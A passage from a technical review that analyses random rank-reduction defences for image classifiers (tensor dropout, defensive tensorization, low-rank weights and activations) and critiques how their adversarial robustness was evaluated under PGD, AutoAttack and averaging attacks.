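Training with random masks has the same average effect as training without them and adding a penalty. Let t_r be what component r contributes to one output, and let y be the target. The masked output is Σλ_r t_r. Each mask has mean θ and variance θ(1 − θ), and the expected squared error is the squared error of the mean plus the variance:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\big(y-\textstyle\sum_r\lambda_r t_r\big)^2\Big] = \big(y-\theta\textstyle\sum_r t_r\big)^2 + \theta(1-\theta)\textstyle\sum_r t_r^2$$

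For the input (1, 0), the first output of the toy layer is 4, with contributions of 3 and 1 from its two components. If the target is also 4 and θ = 0.8, the mean output is 3.2. The first term is then 0.8² = 0.64 and the second is 0.16 × (9 + 1) = 1.6, for a total of 2.24. Listing the four possible masks gives the same answer:

| Components kept | Probability | Output | Squared error | Probability × error |
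|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the 3 | 0.16 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Only the 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 9 | 1.44 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0 | 16 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 2.24 |

The first version of the paper divides the masked output by θ to correct its mean. This removes the first term here and changes the factor on the second to (1 − θ)/θ. A network can make the same change by scaling up its weights, so the two versions have the same best solutions.

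The penalty favours spreading an answer over many components. Contributions of 2 and 2 also add up to 4, but their expected error is 1.92 instead of 2.24. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proves a strong form of this for linear networks with one hidden layer: at the best solution, every hidden unit has the same product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes. The proof relies on rotating the hidden units, which means replacing them with mixtures of one another. This is generally not possible in a CP layer, because a mixture of rank-one patterns is usually not rank-one.

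It is unclear why this penalty should stop an attacker. Suppose the layer uses a spare component to split the contribution of 3 into two identical components of 1.5. The sum of squares for that part falls from 9 to 4.5, but with all components present, the layer still computes the same function and so has the same adversarial examples. When spare components run out, the penalty does restrict the function and might favour a more robust one, but the derivation does not show that it will.

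The derivation is also exact only for squared error. Image classifiers train on a different loss, cross-entropy, for which it is only a guide.

### Where the printed formula holds

The penalty that Kolbeinsson and colleagues print in their final text differs from the one above. If w_ri is the weight that component r gives to activation x_i for the chosen output, the derivation gives, for one image,

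$$\theta(1-\theta)\sum_r\Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ri}\Big)^2 \qquad\text{where they print}\qquad \theta(1-\theta)\sum_r\sum_i x_i^2 w_{ri}^2$$

The printed version squares each term before adding them up, which leaves out all the products of two different activations. For the first output of the toy layer at θ = 0.8, the results are:

| Input | Contributions | Derived penalty | Printed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
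| (1, 0) | 3 and 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| (1, 1) | 6 and 0 | 5.76 | 3.20 |
| (1, −1) | 0 and 2 | 0.64 | 3.20 |

The formulas give the same value for (1, 0) because only one activation is nonzero. They give different values for each of the other two inputs, but the average of 5.76 and 0.64 is 3.20, so the formulas match on average over a dataset that contains both inputs equally often. In general, the averages match if the product of any two different activations averages to zero, as it does when the activations are uncorrelated and have zero mean. Otherwise, they match only if the missing terms cancel.

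In the first version of the paper, the penalty depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on the data. That version cites a lemma by Mianjy and colleagues, who explicitly assume that the inputs are uncorrelated in this sense and have an average square of one.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested their formula on synthetic data that meets these conditions. They built a 25 × 25 × 25 weight tensor from 15 random components, generated 10,000 inputs with entries drawn independently from a normal distribution, and trained one model with random masks and another with the explicit penalty. The two models' loss curves coincided, but this test could not have revealed the missing products.

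The activations that enter the final layer of a ResNet are never negative, because the layer before it replaces negative values with zero. The product of two activations therefore averages to zero only if they are never both active on the same image. For a component that gives equal weight to 49 equal activations, the derived penalty is 49 times the printed one. The printed formula describes the masks' effect poorly, but this does not affect the paper's image results, because those networks were trained with the random masks themselves.

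The printed Tucker formula is also incomplete because it treats the core coefficients as if they survived independently, when two coefficients that share a vector also share its mask. Suppose two coefficients contribute 3 and 1, share one vector, and each have another vector of their own. At θ = 0.8 the true variance is 2.92, but treating them as independent gives 2.30. The extra terms from shared masks can remain even when the activations are uncorrelated. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (Mianjy and Arora, 2019) reports a similar result for linear networks with several layers, where dropout produces the simple penalty plus other terms.

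### Accuracy without an attacker

On CIFAR-100, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared several final layers on the same 18-layer ResNet:

| Final layer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 75.88% |
| Fully connected, ordinary dropout | 75.84% |
| Tucker | 76.02% |
| Tucker, tensor dropout | 76.05% |
| CP | 75.77% |
| CP, tensor dropout | 76.19% |

Tensor dropout does not lower accuracy. It raises accuracy by 0.03 points with the Tucker layer and 0.42 points with the CP layer, but with 10,000 test images each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.43 points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

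On ImageNet, the ordinary ResNet-101 reached 77.1% accuracy. With a Tucker layer and tensor dropout, it reached 77.7% at θ = 0.9 and 0.8, 77.4% at 0.7 and 78.0% at 0.6. The gain looks real but small. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report no result here for a Tucker layer without dropout, so the gain may come from the factorised layer rather than the dropout. The lack of a steady trend in θ gives this explanation some support.

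The clearest benefit came in predicting a person's age from a brain scan. The team trained a three-dimensional ResNet on 5,700 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested it on another 1,000. The average error was 3.23 years with a fully connected final layer, 2.99 with a Tucker layer, 2.77 with a Tucker layer and tensor dropout, and 2.58 with a CP layer and tensor dropout. In the Tucker network, factorising the final layer and adding tensor dropout each reduced the error by a little over 0.2 years. The task uses squared error, so the penalty derived above applies directly.

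They then added Gaussian noise to the test scans. Once the noise variance exceeded a tenth of the signal variance, the fully connected network did worse than a model that predicts the average age for everyone, which has an error of 7.9 years. At that point the standard deviation of the noise is still only about a third of the signal's. The networks with tensor dropout were significantly more robust over five runs. The noise is not computed from gradients, so gradient masking cannot have inflated the result. This result is good evidence that tensor dropout helps against random noise, but not that it helps against attacks.

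### One-step attacks on CIFAR-100

The first version of the paper measured adversarial robustness with FGSM on 1,000 CIFAR-100 test images. It compared tensor dropout at several rates with a Tucker layer that used ordinary dropout on individual weights, and concluded that networks with tensor dropout were much more robust than the alternatives.

This comparison favours whichever method adds more noise, if the masks stay on during the attack. Suppose a score is the sum of n equal contributions, each kept with probability θ. Its standard deviation, as a share of its mean, is

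$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\theta}{\theta n}}$$

At θ = 0.8, the relative standard deviation is 5% for 100 components, compared with about 0.16% for ordinary dropout on the individual weights of a flattened layer with 100,352 inputs. Random deletions of single weights almost average out, while deleting whole components noticeably changes the scores and gradients. Deleting components therefore does more to weaken an attack that takes one step along one random gradient, even if the average classifier is no better.

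### PGD on ImageNet

The final text adds a stronger test, PGD on ImageNet at three budgets:

| Final layer | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | 26.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Tensor dropout, θ = 0.6 | 47.1% | 27.9% | 13.5% |

An increase from 0.8% to 27.9% would be remarkable for a network trained without adversarial examples. The gain almost disappears at θ = 0.8, although clean accuracy is within 0.3 points of its value at θ = 0.6.

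The size of the budgets is uncertain. Kolbeinsson and colleagues give each budget as a number λ (unrelated to the masks) and use a step size of 1, which makes sense if both are in brightness levels. But in the FGSM tests, λ is in units of 0.001. On pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about a quarter of a brightness level, so the same λ could describe budgets that differ by a factor of four. If the attack worked on images after the usual rescaling, the unit would be different again. The baseline's 26.0% at the smallest budget is consistent with a very small perturbation, a weak attack or both.

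The attack was short. It took the smaller of λ + 4 and 1.25λ steps, so two or three for λ = 2 and ten for λ = 8. With ten steps of size 1, a pixel can reach the full budget of 8 only if at most one step has the wrong sign. Ten steps may be enough against an ordinary network, but against a random one they are too few for the noise to average out much, as in the SAP paper's attack. Kolbeinsson and colleagues did not use EOT either.

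### Whether the masks stay on

The paper is inconsistent about whether the masks are still random when the network classifies an image. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe the rank as random during training and inference in their introduction, but as random only during training in two later passages. *Tensor Methods in Computer Vision and Deep Learning*, a review with some of the same authors, also describes tensor dropout as randomisation during training. *Tensor Hooks*, a guide to the TensorLy software library, which implements the method, gives commands for adding tensor dropout to a layer and removing it, but does not specify whether to remove it at test time.

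The clean results suggest that the masks were off. At θ = 0.6, each pass deletes 87% of the coefficients in a Tucker core, yet this setting had the highest clean accuracy. For one of their ImageNet attacks, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used half the full rank. If that means three or four vectors for each of the two grid modes, random masks would delete every vector in at least one of those modes on 5–12% of passes, and the layer would then output nothing useful. A single random pass could hardly reach 78.0% accuracy under those conditions.

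If the masks are off, the attack used the exact gradient, and the PGD results are evidence that training with random rank produces a more robust classifier. There is no such evidence for any other defence discussed so far without adversarial training. The small number of attack steps would still be a weakness, and the scale of the scores might be another. Unless the code rescales the output, switching off the masks of a Tucker layer multiplies its average output by 1/θ⁴, which is 2.4 at θ = 0.8 and 7.7 at θ = 0.6. Larger scores leave the predicted label unchanged but can make the gradient of the ordinary loss vanish, which would fit the sudden gain at θ = 0.6. AutoAttack's ratio loss would avoid this problem.

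If the masks were on, each attack step used the gradient from one random draw instead of the mean gradient. A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the contributions of different core coefficients to the gradient are unrelated, and that the mean gradient is spread evenly over the pixels. The gradient from one draw then has a cosine similarity of θ² with the mean gradient, or 0.64 at θ = 0.8 and 0.36 at θ = 0.6. For a loss that is linear in the pixels, ten steps with a budget of 8 would achieve about 72% of the loss increase that the mean gradient would give at θ = 0.8, but only 37% at θ = 0.6. The defence would again appear to start working between the two settings, without any change in the average classifier.

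Random masks could also give some real protection. In the toy layer, an attack on what the two inputs have in common has no effect when the mask deletes the first component. As with random ensembles, this gain has to outweigh the damage that deletion does to each surviving subset.

A proper test would take unusually little compute because all the randomness is in the last layer. An attacker can run the convolutional layers once, draw a thousand masks for the final layer, average the gradients with respect to that layer's input, and backpropagate the average through the convolutional layers once. The attacker can also get the exact average scores in a single pass by keeping every component and scaling the output by θ for a CP layer, or θ⁴ for a Tucker layer. Neither shortcut works when the convolutional layers are also random, as in defensive tensorization.

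## Defensive tensorization: random rank in every convolutional layer

In *Defensive Tensorization*, Bulat, Kossaifi and colleagues (2021) moved tensor dropout from the final layer into every convolutional layer. Dropout stays on at test time, so each image passes through a newly sampled network. On CIFAR-10, they report that accuracy under PGD rises from 0% to 42.9% without adversarial training, and to 75.4% with it. The 75.4% is higher than the AutoAttack accuracy of any fixed network on the RobustBench leaderboard, even though the network is small and was trained without extra images.

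### Masking every kernel

The weights of a convolutional layer, its kernel, form a tensor with four modes: output channel, input channel, row and column. Bulat and colleagues store each kernel in Tucker form, as a core G and a list of vectors for each mode. On every pass, each vector survives with keep probability θ, and the layer uses

$$\tilde{\mathcal W} = \sum_{p,q,s,t} \lambda^{F}_p\,\lambda^{C}_q\,\lambda^{H}_s\,\lambda^{W}_t\; G_{pqst}\; f_p \circ c_q \circ h_s \circ w_t$$

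where each λ is 1 or 0. In practice the code picks out the surviving entries of the core and rebuilds the kernel from them. To save time, training starts from a network that has already learned the task without masks.

As in tensor dropout, a core coefficient survives with probability θ⁴, or about 81% at θ = 0.95, 66% at θ = 0.9 and 41% at θ = 0.8. Dropout is coarser in the row and column modes, because a 3 × 3 kernel has at most three vectors for each. At θ = 0.8, there is a 1.6% chance that one of these two modes loses every vector, which sets the whole kernel to zero. The usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has 17 such kernels, so if the masks cover every mode, as the formula implies, about a quarter of passes lose at least one kernel. The network still classifies 90.1% of clean images correctly, presumably because its skip connections carry the signal around a missing layer.

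Bulat and colleagues present the rebuilt kernels as the main advance over SAP and dropout, because they are dense, whereas the older methods set activations or weights to zero and lose accuracy. The toy matrix shows how little this changes for an attacker. Deleting (1, −1) from its list of row vectors leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which contains no zeros, while SAP left a column of zeros. Both matrices have rank one, and both ignore one kind of input. The difference is in which input they ignore. Density may help clean accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect that averaging over draws will stop working.

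### Reported accuracy on CIFAR-10

The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the training process and the gradients, but not the random seed that determines the masks. This is a fair threat model for a random network. The attacks are FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. The attack budgets are given in brightness levels.

| Attack | Budget | Undefended | θ = 0.95 | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.8 | θ = 0.95, adversarial training |
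|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95.3% | 94.5% | 93.0% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| FGSM | 8 | 22.5% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| PGD | 2 | 22.9% | 64.4% | 72.3% | 76.2% | 84.9% |
| PGD | 8 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 28.1% | 42.9% | 75.4% |
| PGD | 16 | 0.0% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| BIM | 8 | 0.0% | 26.6% | 33.1% | 45.5% | |
| BIM | 16 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 33.0% | 42.4% | |
| AutoAttack | 8 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% | 37.5% | |

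For plain adversarial training, the paper lists 86.6% clean accuracy and 76%, 44% and 20% under PGD at the three budgets. The masks alone roughly match adversarial training at two and eight levels and beat it at 16. Combining the two is much more accurate under PGD than either alone, and clean accuracy is 2.9 points higher than with adversarial training alone. PNI showed the same pattern on ImageNet, but under an averaging attack its gain became a loss.

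Bulat and colleagues suggest that a network trained with masks cannot rely on any single component and therefore learns more robust features. If so, the trained weights should resist attacks with the masks switched off, but the paper doesn't report testing this. Its appendix offers a different explanation, which is a good description of gradient masking. The masks change the loss on each pass, "making it hard to converge to a fixed attack".

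### An AutoAttack result that is too high

Bulat and colleagues acknowledge that their model is noticeably less robust to AutoAttack than to PGD and leave the matter to future work, but this is true only at θ = 0.8. At θ = 0.95 and θ = 0.9, accuracy is 3.0 and 7.3 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, even though PGD ran for only ten steps. AutoAttack includes two stronger versions of PGD, so it must have malfunctioned on these networks.

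The likely cause is the version of AutoAttack used, which the paper does not specify. According to the software's documentation, the version for random networks runs only when the user asks for it. In September 2021, a month before the paper appeared, Croce and Hein added automatic checks for networks that the standard version may not suit, so anyone who ran the standard version before then would have received no warning.

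Against a random network, the standard version of AutoAttack uses one noisy gradient per step and tests each altered image on a single pass. An image that fooled the network under one set of masks may not fool it under the next. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the software to test each image on 20 passes and keep the version that the network misclassifies most often, which raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 points. A single pass can also overstate the attack's success, as with DIGN, because one unlucky draw is enough to count an image as misclassified. The 37.5% is therefore hard to interpret, even as an average.

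Based on the most successful attack on each network at eight levels, robust accuracy is at most 26.6% for θ = 0.95, 28.1% for θ = 0.9 and 37.5% for θ = 0.8. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's older list of results keeps 43.21% under AutoAttack. Defensive tensorization without adversarial training is therefore less robust than the standard defence, even on its own published numbers.

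### Larger budgets and a harder dataset

At θ = 0.95, accuracy under BIM rises from 26.6% to 27.0% when the budget doubles from eight levels to 16. Accuracy that rises with the budget is one sign of a failing attack, although this rise is within sampling error. It is more worrying that doubling the budget had no effect at either θ = 0.95 or θ = 0.9. Plain adversarial training lost more than half its accuracy under PGD over the same range.

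The attacks followed the same short schedule as those on tensor dropout, with steps of one level and two, ten and 20 steps for the three budgets. The small number of noisy steps probably explains some of the reported robustness, but not the flat accuracy, because the number of steps doubles along with the budget. Accuracy more likely stayed flat because the gradients on many images were close to zero or pointed in useless directions, so extra steps achieved nothing.

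The results on CIFAR-100 are stranger still:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | PGD, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.2% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| θ = 0.95 | 68.9% | 57.5% | 36.7% | 26.6% |
| θ = 0.9 | 67.2% | 58.3% | 38.6% | 29.0% |
| θ = 0.8 | 62.6% | 55.3% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| θ = 0.95, adversarial training | 60.4% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| θ = 0.9, adversarial training | 58.6% | 57.4% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
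| θ = 0.8, adversarial training | 56.7% | 55.2% | 51.8% | 49.5% |

On CIFAR-100, the θ = 0.95 network has 36.7% accuracy at a perturbation budget of eight levels. This is almost ten points more than on CIFAR-10, although there are 100 classes instead of ten and clean accuracy is 25.6 points lower. The gap is similar at θ = 0.9. Robust accuracy is normally much lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For example, the ResNet-18 in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-100 list has 18.95% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, raising the budget from two levels to 16 lowers the θ = 0.95 network's accuracy by only 6.8 points. There are no AutoAttack results for defensive tensorization on CIFAR-100, or for any network that combines its masks with adversarial training.

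The paper also tests binary networks, which store each weight and activation as a single bit. At θ = 0.99, the defence drops about 4% of the core coefficients on each pass, yet accuracy under PGD at eight levels rises from 0.1% to 47.9%. The full-precision network gained less when it lost 59% of its coefficients. Binary networks are awkward to attack even without the defence, because the function that rounds each value to a bit has no useful derivative and the attacker has to substitute another. Bulat and colleagues tried three substitutes on the undefended network but report only one set of results for the defended one. Such a small amount of randomness seems unlikely to have made the classifier that much more robust.

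### Twenty draws against an unnamed model

Bulat and colleagues did run an attack designed for random networks. At each of 500 steps, it adds up the gradients from as many as 20 fresh draws of the masks. They label the results BPDA, but the procedure they describe is EOT, with no substitute gradient in the backward pass. They ran it on their "best model" without identifying it. Two networks are plausible candidates:

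| Network | Attack | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Best model" | 500 steps, up to 20 draws each | 83.3% | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| θ = 0.8 | Short PGD, one draw per step | 76.2% | 42.9% | 34.3% |
| θ = 0.95, adversarial training | Short PGD, one draw per step | 84.9% | 75.4% | 59.8% |

If the best model is the θ = 0.8 network, the long attack did 7 to 12 points worse than the short one at every budget, so it must have failed, perhaps because of a coding error or a bad step size. In that case, the 54.9% does not measure the network's robustness, and the AutoAttack result of 37.5% remains the best available bound.

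The best model is more likely to be the one with adversarial training. The defended network in the paper's black-box tests has the same 89.5% clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network, and the appendix describes loss plots that include adversarial training as showing the best model. If so, the attack worked, and the reported 75.4% was at least 20.5 points too high. The network would still be 11 points ahead of the 44% listed for plain adversarial training, which would be a strong result for a ResNet-18 if it held up against stronger attacks.

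Bulat and colleagues add that raising the number of draws to 20 did not significantly increase the attack's success. If the second reading is right, most of the 20-point drop would then come from the extra steps, which also average out noise because each step uses new masks.

Averaging the gradient over 20 draws may well be adequate at θ = 0.95, but this is much more doubtful at θ = 0.8. The rough estimate used earlier for tensor dropout gives a cosine similarity of θ² between the gradient from one draw of a masked Tucker layer and the mean gradient. If the noise in different layers is independent, these factors multiply. For θ = 0.95 and five layers, a single draw has a similarity of 0.60 and an average of 20 draws has 0.96. With all 20 convolutions of a ResNet-18, the figures fall to 0.13 and 0.50. For θ = 0.8, they are already 0.11 and 0.43 with five layers. Skip connections let part of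 the gradient bypass each layer, so the true values are probably higher than the estimates for 20 layers.

Using more draws takes a lot of computation because the final-layer shortcut that works against tensor dropout is not available here. Each draw needs a full forward and backward pass, so 500 steps with 20 draws each take 10,000 gradient computations per image.

### The "omniscient" attacker

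Using the gradient of a fixed network would avoid this problem, and an attack that did so finally broke SAP. Bulat and colleagues tried a similar attack in a test they call omniscient. They trained a network at θ = 0.9, built adversarial images against its unmasked weights, and classified those images with the masks on.

| Attack on the θ = 0.9 network | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
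| PGD on the masked network | 72.3% | 28.1% | 27.4% |
| PGD on the unmasked weights | 82.5% | 74.1% | 53.9% |
| BIM on the masked network | 69.5% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| BIM on the unmasked weights | 81.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |

"Defensive Tensorization" concludes that the network is robust even to an attacker with full access to the weights. But the attacker in the paper's main tests already had the weights, since only the seed was secret. The test behind this conclusion is a transfer attack, which builds a perturbation for one network and tries it on another. At eight levels, it leaves accuracy under PGD 46 points higher than the direct attack does, so someone with full knowledge would use the direct attack. An attacker who knew everything, including the masks for the next pass, could run PGD on exactly that network, but the paper does not include this test.

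The BIM results barely change while the budget grows eightfold, which is another sign that the attack is not working. Part of the problem may be that the kernels are too large. With every coefficient present, a kernel is on average 1/0.9⁴ ≈ 1.5 times as large as during training, and the published formula has no factor to correct for this. The excess could compound from layer to layer and inflate the class scores until the gradient vanishes. A better attack would multiply each core by θ⁴ in the backward pass and keep the real masks in the forward pass, as BPDA did with SAP. Because the layers between the kernels are not linear, even a scaled network only approximates the average of the random ones, so a careful tester would also run EOT.

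Bulat and colleagues call the omniscient attacker an extreme case and suggest storing the full weights safely, so that the network receives only the rebuilt kernels. That would require keeping the weights secret, which abandons the white-box assumption.

The black-box test is also weak. The undefended network keeps 82.3% accuracy under the black-box PGD attack at eight levels, compared with 0% under the direct attack, so these images are easy to resist even without a defence. The paper reports that its method is more robust in all cases, but the undefended network has higher accuracy in five of the nine comparisons, including all three at two levels.

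### Four masks against one

To show that the tensor structure matters, Bulat and colleagues repeated the experiment with each kernel flattened into a matrix. At θ = 0.95 the tensor version does better throughout:

| Factorisation | Clean | FGSM, 8 levels | BIM, 8 levels | PGD, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 94.5% | 65.4% | 26.6% | 27.0% |
| Matrix | 93.7% | 52.8% | 17.5% | 16.9% |

"Defensive Tensorization" attributes the tensor version's greater robustness to its preserving structure that flattening discards. But the matrix version masks only the output channels, while the tensor version masks each of the four modes. With θ at 0.95 for both, 95% of the matrix coefficients survive each pass, compared with only 81% of the tensor coefficients. Deleting more coefficients itself raises measured robustness: lowering θ from 0.95 to 0.8 in the tensor network added 15.9 points under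 PGD, more than the 10.1-point gap between tensor and matrix. A fairer comparison would set θ to about 0.81 for the matrix. The tensor version has slightly higher clean accuracy despite its heavier masking, which suggests that tensors at least tolerate random deletion better.

They also compared their method with defensive dropout, which randomly drops activations in a fully connected layer at test time. On the network design from the defensive dropout paper, accuracy under PGD was 43.8% with tensorization and 35.2% with dropout. Both defences are random, and they tested neither against an averaging attack here, so tensorization may have scored higher because it disturbs the gradient more.

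### Later tensor defences

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of defensive tensorization. Later papers cite it and propose other designs. *Robust Adversarial Defense by Tensor Factorization* (Bhattarai, Kaymak and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related method, block-term dropout, which factorises the weights of a fully connected layer into blocks and applies dropout to the factors. The paper itself proposes a defence without randomness, which cuts the image into overlapping patches, stacks them into a tensor, replaces the tensor with a low-rank approximation and reassembles the image before classifying it. It also factorises the network's weights, partly to make the network faster.

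With this denoiser, a ResNet-18 keeps 70.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked by AutoAttack at eight levels, compared with 70.69% for the leaderboard's top entry at the time. On CIFAR-100, their best result is 42.68%, a hundredth of a point above the leader. They conclude that the defence outperforms all other defences based on tensor factorisation. However, they ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and then passed the attacked images through the denoiser, whereas the leaderboard entries faced attacks on the complete system. The 70.24% therefore measures how well a low-rank approximation removes a perturbation that was not designed to survive it. An adaptive attack would include the denoiser, and would not need to average over random draws because the denoiser is fixed.

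Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, argue that low-rank denoising suits Gaussian noise better than adversarial perturbations. Adversarial perturbations follow the statistics of the images more closely, so an approximation fitted to an attacked image tends to reproduce the attack. Their purifier first shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which makes the perturbation look more like Gaussian noise, and fits a chain of small tensors to the result. It then rebuilds the full-size image in stages. Each stage keeps the reconstruction close to the coarser version and allows for a limited worst-case perturbation between the reconstruction and the input image.

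They report average robust accuracy 26.45 points higher than adversarial training across several types of perturbation budget. They also argue that existing attacks will work poorly because the purifier has no fixed parameters and solves a new optimisation problem for every image. Like random masks, this makes the gradient harder to compute but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. An attacker could try BPDA here too, running the purifier in the forward pass and treating it as if it left the image unchanged in the backward pass.

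*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses factorised weights, but without the random masks. It trains low-rank layers with a robustness penalty, which applies to the small core tensor in convolutional layers. The weights are fixed after training, so an attacker can use the network's exact gradient.

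## Low-rank weights without randomness

Random rank reduction makes a network's weights random and also lowers their rank, so either change could explain its reported robustness. One way to separate the two effects is to lower the rank without adding randomness, which lets an attacker use exact gradients. Several groups have tried this since 2018. They disagree about whether low rank helps, partly because the relative sizes of a matrix's components matter as well as their number.

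### The case for low rank

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches inputs along its main directions. The toy matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 4) stretches (1, 1) by 6 and (1, −1) by 2, so those are its singular values. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. In a trained network hardly any are exactly zero, so Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, used a softer measure, the effective rank:

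$$\bar r(W) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

A matrix with k equal singular values has an effective rank of √k, and one dominated by a single value has an effective rank close to 1. The toy matrix has an effective rank of 8/√40, or 1.26, out of a possible 1.41. The sparsity measure is the same ratio computed from the absolute values of the matrix entries, and it is low when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

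Langenberg and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Adversarial training made the MNIST network's weights sparser and lowered their effective rank, most clearly in the first layer. In the convolutional network, it made the weights of the first two layers much sparser but lowered the effective rank of the second only slightly. They then trained networks on clean images with penalties on the absolute weights and on the sum of the singular values. They tested these networks against FGSM, 20 steps of PGD and a third gradient method, all with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The attacks fooled the ordinary networks on nearly every image and the penalised ones much less often, although Langenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties protected less well than adversarial training.

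On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 89.2% with the sparsity penalty alone to 84.0% when the strongest singular-value penalty was added. The measure of attack success counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so a network can improve its score by misclassifying difficult images from the start.

There is a sound argument that low rank might help. Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 1 and 0.5 on two pixels, and the second pixel is black in every real image. The second weight has no effect on clean accuracy, but an attacker can brighten that pixel, which raises the worst-case shift in the score from ε to 1.5ε. Langenberg and colleagues prove a more general version for images confined to a subspace, under a condition on sparsity. MNIST has pixels near the edge that are black in every training image. Ordinary training leaves their first-layer weights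 at the random starting values, while a penalty shrinks them, which may explain some of the benefit on MNIST. Fewer such gains are available on photographs, and random deletion is as likely to remove useful components as useless ones.

### Low-rank activations

*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) lowers the rank of the activations instead of the weights. During training, a side branch learns a low-rank matrix, and the network is penalised for the error in reproducing the activations with that matrix. A second penalty stops the activations from shrinking to zero, which would trivially satisfy the first. The finished network doesn't use the branch.

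Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-rank activations. For two images, a layer might output (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1), which together have rank one. Replacing the negative values with zero, as most networks do, gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which have rank two.

On CIFAR-10, a 50-layer ResNet had 95.4% clean accuracy with or without the penalty. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was very different:

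| Budget in brightness levels | Ordinary network | Low-rank activations | Low-rank activations, attack images from the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

The transferred images lower accuracy far more than the direct attack does, so the 78.5% is at least 21.7 points too high. Under the direct attack, accuracy also barely changes when the budget grows from eight to 20 levels. The network is deterministic, so gradient masking does not require random weights. The attack was weak even on the ordinary network, which kept 31.0% accuracy at eight levels, when networks of this kind usually keep almost none.

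An 18-layer ResNet showed no such reversal, and its gain was much smaller. Accuracy at eight levels rose from 26.7% to 31.3% with one penalised layer and 37.6% with two. Low-rank activations also helped against random noise. When Sanyal and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 40% of the pixels, one penalised layer raised the network's accuracy from 57.7% to 75.1%. Like the tensor dropout results on brain scans, this is good evidence of robustness to noise but provides very little evidence of robustness to attacks.

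Their comparisons with low-rank weights are more relevant to random rank reduction. When they replaced the penalty with an explicit low-rank layer, an attacker needed about as much perturbation to fool the network on half the images as with the ordinary network. This layer resembles the final layer of a tensor dropout network with its masks switched off. In a separate test on the 50-layer network, a method that limits only the largest singular value of each layer gave 43.8% accuracy at eight levels, while one that also lowers a soft measure of rank gave 37.6%. These numbers are unreliable because the attack was weak, but they give no sign that lowering the rank of the weights helps.

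### RankMin and RankMax

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested Langenberg and colleagues' claims on larger networks by both lowering and raising rank. They first trained each network as usual, then trained it for 15 more epochs, changing its rank periodically and letting it recover through further training after each change. RankMin lowers rank by setting every singular value below a threshold to zero. RankMax raises effective rank by reducing every singular value above a limit to that limit, which makes the values more equal.

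They used ResNet-18 with and without its skip connections. The attack was 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of eight levels for adversarially trained networks and one level for ordinary ones:

| Dataset and network | Training | Rank unchanged | RankMax | RankMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with skips | Adversarial | 35.38% | 35.55% | 33.68% |
| CIFAR-10, no skips | Adversarial | 35.95% | 36.45% | 33.97% |
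| CIFAR-100, with skips | Adversarial | 17.81% | 16.80% | 16.64% |
| CIFAR-100, no skips | Adversarial | 17.62% | 17.72% | 16.77% |
| CIFAR-10, with skips | Ordinary | 31.98% | 22.01% | 31.53% |
| CIFAR-10, no skips | Ordinary | 31.34% | 18.81% | 30.37% |
| CIFAR-100, with skips | Ordinary | 17.50% | 16.95% | 17.63% |
| CIFAR-100, no skips | Ordinary | 13.70% | 11.74% | 13.53% |

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that high rank did better than low rank under adversarial training, and that rank plays little or no role in these networks' performance. RankMax beats RankMin in all four adversarially trained networks, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. Compared with leaving the rank alone, RankMax is at most half a point better, which is about one standard error for 10,000 test images, and on one network it is a point worse.

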